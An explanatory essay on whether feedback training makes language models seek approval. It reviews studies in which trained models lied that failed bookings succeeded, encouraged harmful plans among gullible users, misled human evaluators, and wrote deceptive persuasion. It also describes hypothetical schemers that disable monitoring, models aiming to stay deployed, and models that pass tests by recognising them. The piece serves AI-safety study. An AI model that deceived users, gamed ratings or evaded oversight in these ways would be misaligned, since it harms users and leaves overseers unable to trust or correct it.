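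*Fitness-seekers* aim for selection, or something close to it such as reward, for its own sake. *Schemers* also aim to be selected, but only because influence after release would help them reach some other long-term goal. *Kludges* are collections of narrower aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering users or writing code that returns the answers a test expects.

If one behaviour earns the most reward, all three patterns produce it during training, so ratings can't be used to distinguish them. They would behave differently after release. A schemer might disable the systems that monitor it, while a kludge that flatters people would probably just keep flattering them. The post argues that developers should therefore look for the motivation behind reward hacking instead of only counting how often it happens.

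The imagined model that aims to stay deployed would be a fitness-seeker or a schemer, depending on why it has that aim. The welfare model is not one of the three candidates. If some users reward flattery, a model that always refuses to flatter gets less than the maximum reward, so a process that selected only for reward would eventually replace it. But real training stops far short of the maximum, and other rewards can favor honesty. A model could therefore stay mostly honest with only slightly lower ratings.

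The post also notes that its method leaves out the effect of a model's own reflection on its motives, which "might be the dominant cause", and changes that might occur after release if models gain better memory or communicate more with one another.

People also disagree about whether training tends to produce models that aim at ratings at all. One argument against this is that reward only strengthens the computations that came before it. A model rewarded for fixing bugs gets better at noticing and fixing bugs. Thoughts about reward become stronger only if they were already helping to produce the rewarded answers. Selecting for a result also doesn't guarantee that what gets selected will aim at it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet many people use contraception.

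This argument is weaker for language models than for a robot that starts with no knowledge. Pretraining text describes reinforcement learning and thumbs-up buttons, so a model may already be able to represent the idea of being rated when post-training begins. If people clicked thumbs-up exactly when an answer made them happy, the ratings could not determine whether the model learned to make people happy or to get clicks. When these goals lead to different answers, as with flattery that users like but later regret, the ratings favour the goal of getting clicks.

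*Reward is the optimization target*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also points out that the people who design training methods select for reward, because they keep the methods that raise it and drop the others. A company does much the same when it keeps the best of several candidate models. A commenter doubted that this pressure was strong enough to produce models that care about reward. Weaker pressure may still matter, because a crude habit of flattering people can raise the reward even if the model doesn't represent reward at all.

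### Can enough ratings settle it?

Optimists think developers can shape AI systems reliably. In "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from future AI at about 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a response whose author is much more pessimistic. Optimists can also point to the large number of ratings. A model with a goal far from helpfulness would have to give helpful answers in almost every one of millions of interactions, and each lapse would count against it.

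A toy calculation shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose a model acts on an honest goal in some answers and a flattering goal in others, and each rated answer multiplies the odds of the honest goal by exp(0.01 × its average advantage). With the advantage of 0.001 from the earlier example, a million ratings multiply the odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. The model would then act on the honest goal almost every time, even though the two goals differed on only 2% of prompts.

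The same calculation supports the sceptics if the users who see the difference rate flattery 0.1 higher instead of 0.1 lower. A million ratings then multiply the odds in favour of flattery by 22,000. If nobody can see the difference, even a billion ratings leave the odds unchanged. In that case training has selected for seeming helpful, which a model can do with or without being helpful.

The toy model also makes both sides' arguments look stronger than they are. A large network can learn to be honest about business plans without becoming honest about pensions, so training may correct the rated cases without changing the others. Researchers have to measure how far the trained behavior generalizes. OpenAI's experiment with trait rewards is some of the better evidence for the optimists because the benefits extended well beyond the trained conversations, although the rewards came from written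 criteria and not from users.

Sceptics can point to the risky Claude conversations that got more thumbs-ups than average. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations and found severe potential for distorting users' beliefs or taking over their decisions in fewer than one in a thousand, though the rate was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some of the risky conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, or wrote personal messages that users apparently sent word for word. These rare conversations are among the cases where a model aiming at users' welfare would answer differently from one aiming at their approval, and the ratings seem to favour the approval-seeking answers.

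The optimistic case may also hold for some models but not others. A commenter in *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose*, a copy of the same discussion, was optimistic about language models that aren't much smarter than the smartest humans, but unsure whether Pope and Belrose meant their argument to cover much smarter systems. As a model comes to know more than its users, they can see fewer of the differences that matter.

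### Training on simulated approval

Experiments can test parts of the argument by training models on approval and recording what they do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used KTO, which learns from single ratings. They started with Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, a small Meta model whose safety training had made it almost entirely harmless in most of the test settings. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations.

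Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users in a therapy-style chat wanted an excuse to take drugs, the model learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions, and to leave out the drawbacks of smoking when someone was considering starting. In another setting, users asked it to book a trip and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of travelling.

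The booking result matches the imagined pension error. Users tended to give a truthful report of the failure a bad rating, and they gave a false claim of success a good one because they couldn't check it in time.

The researchers then made the therapy chat more realistic by having only some users, whom they called *gameable*, respond well to harmful answers. The prompt described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

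Such a small minority can have this effect because a model that can tell the groups apart earns the most reward by giving bad advice to the 2% and good advice to the 98%. This behaviour is also easy to miss. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even when every user was gameable, and with 2% gameable users the trained model scored the same as the original.

Safeguards helped in some settings but not others. In the therapy chat, adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking.

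That switch from lying to steering looks like a model aiming at approval and trying another route when one is blocked, but reinforcement could also have built up steering as a separate habit. The steering emerged during a new round of training, in which it earned good ratings and passed the filter. The targeting of gameable users also fits a habit with a condition attached, such as "agree if the user seems easily led".

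Some evidence suggests that the models learned something broader than a set of separate habits. Harmful behaviour learned on one topic carried over to other topics, and often to other kinds of conversation. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although it often also showed a willingness to manipulate her. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced an answer. The study shows that ratings can teach harmful habits that spread, but it doesn't establish that any model aimed at approval.

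The study involved no real people and used settings where the researchers expected trouble, so it can't show how often such habits arise in commercial products. Its central assumption, that at least a few users reward answers that are bad for them, is hard to doubt after the GPT‑4o episode.

### The same rewards, different models

A follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), shows how much depends on the model before training. The researchers trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters in three of the same settings, with half the simulated users gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than the others, then calculated the correlation between this gap and model size. A correlation of 1 would mean that larger models always had larger gaps, and −1 that they always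 had smaller ones.

| Setting | Correlation between model size and the gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy chat | −0.84 |
| Advice on trying something harmful | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy chat and more harmful in the other two settings. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step. When the prompt described the chatbot as a therapist, larger models were no longer more harmful. The results came close to those of the therapy chat only after the researchers also stated users' vulnerabilities openly and removed differences in writing style. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at noticing and exploiting hints, such as a message that begs for reassurance.

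Safety training also mattered. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited gameable users in the therapy chat about as much as the smallest chat models did, while safety-trained 7-billion-parameter chat models showed little or no exploitation. The method here, unlike KTO, compares several answers to the same prompt, so training can strengthen only behavior the model already produces fairly regularly. If a model almost never encourages drug use, training can do little to strengthen that behavior.

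The versions of Alibaba's Qwen model with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began training with no gap between the two groups. The 4-billion version stayed that way for about half of training, so a developer who stopped checking then would have judged it safe. It then deteriorated quickly and ended up worse than the smaller versions.

In this experiment, safe answers could also earn high rewards. For example, asking the user a question raised the reward in both advice settings. When a harmful and a harmless answer please a user equally, the rating doesn't favor either one, so the starting model has more influence. The results support the view that ratings alone don't determine a model's goal. However, they come from AI judges, and the judge that supplied the rewards agreed poorly with a second AI model about how satisfied users would be.

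Models can also be trained on an audience's approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers, played by GPT‑4o‑mini, chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winners and the readers' comments. The table shows how often the trained model beat its original version, and how often another AI model judged its messages to contain misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (elsewhere).

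| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception usually rose with popularity, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's abstract makes the increases sound more dramatic by reporting relative changes, and for sales and elections it pairs the gain from one training run with the harm from another. Llama's "14.0% rise" in deceptive marketing is about three extra messages in 1,024. Qwen's social media posts are stronger evidence, with about 32 extra. Greater popularity didn't require more deception, since Llama's posts became both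 more popular and less deceptive.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, and people preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons. What the model learned from simulated readers therefore also worked on humans. Since the two models moved in opposite directions on social media, the experiment looks more like evidence of learned writing habits than of a shared goal of deceiving people.

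*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that training on feedback from biased users unintentionally made models more dishonest. It cautions that its experiments may not represent large-scale training on human feedback.

### More convincing, but no more correct?

Experiments with simulated users don't show whether a model can learn to fool real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems, where they knew the right answers. For the stories, a 7-billion-parameter model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it with one of two reward models. One was based on votes from LM Arena, and the other on people's judgements of such arguments. For programming, another model received a reward if its code passed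 the two easiest tests for each problem.

The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and ten students who could program. The readers had three minutes to judge each story answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval, percentage points | Wrong answers people accepted, before → after training |
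|---|---|---|
| Stories, LM Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness. The model that answered questions about stories then invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The model that wrote programs produced code that was harder to read and could pass the evaluators' own tests while failing the full set. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models were more often right and misled people much less when they were wrong.

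The story results have a serious problem, which Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found when they tried to build on the work. Carroll also co-led the study of gameable users, and all three accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models were never given the stories. The model answering the questions was given only the first 482 tokens of texts that averaged about 5,000. GPT‑4o judged that in 86–88% of cases the shortened text didn't contain enough information to settle the question. Because the model usually couldn't work out the answer and wasn't rewarded for getting it right, it gave the same letter about 98% of the time in their reruns.

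Chandna and colleagues repeated the LM Arena vote experiment, this time using a newer model, the full stories and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying near 50%, and they saw no reward hacking, in which reward rises while accuracy falls. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the new model and prompt, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking did not return. In their summary, they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. The last result contradicts this, because changing the model and prompt was enough to remove it.

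The replication covered only one of the three set-ups and didn't rerun the human evaluation, so the programming result stands, with some doubt. About 30–35% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read. The original study's first author defended the limited information as realistic because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either, but those judges had other help.

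The flaw makes the story experiment poor evidence about ordinary training, where developers would let a model read the text. The experiment still illustrates the fourth step of the argument, in an extreme form. Training rewarded persuasive arguments when the judge couldn't see the truth, and accuracy improved when the judge could. The original experiment can't show that the model had a goal of misleading people, because the model usually couldn't know the right answer and so couldn't be hiding it. A learned habit of sounding well supported better explains the human results.

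### How could a developer tell a goal from a habit?

To test whether a model aims at approval or just has a habit that ratings rewarded, a developer could change what wins approval and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. Suppose ratings have taught a model to praise people's plans. In a conversation unlike any in its training, the developer tells it that the user gives a thumbs-up only to harsh criticism. A model with a habit of praising will probably still praise the user's plan, while a model that aims at approval will criticise it equally harshly whether it is good or bad.

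A single test of this kind isn't decisive, because a model trained to follow instructions might treat the statement as a request for criticism. The developer would need to vary the cue, for example by letting the model infer the user's taste from her reactions to earlier replies. If the model's answers matched what she would approve of across many unfamiliar cases, including cases where she was plainly wrong, it would be better to describe the model as aiming at approval than to list its many habits.

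Williams and colleagues came close to such a test. Their model gave encouraging answers to users who liked encouragement and sensible advice to users who liked that. But it was trained on both kinds of user, so it could have learned two habits and a rule for choosing between them. The same doubt applies to Cursor's coding model, which learned to ask questions when an edit might earn a penalty.

A model that aimed to stay deployed could pass the test if it recognised it, by giving whatever praise or criticism its developer wanted to see. The developer would have to run the test where the model expected nobody to be checking.
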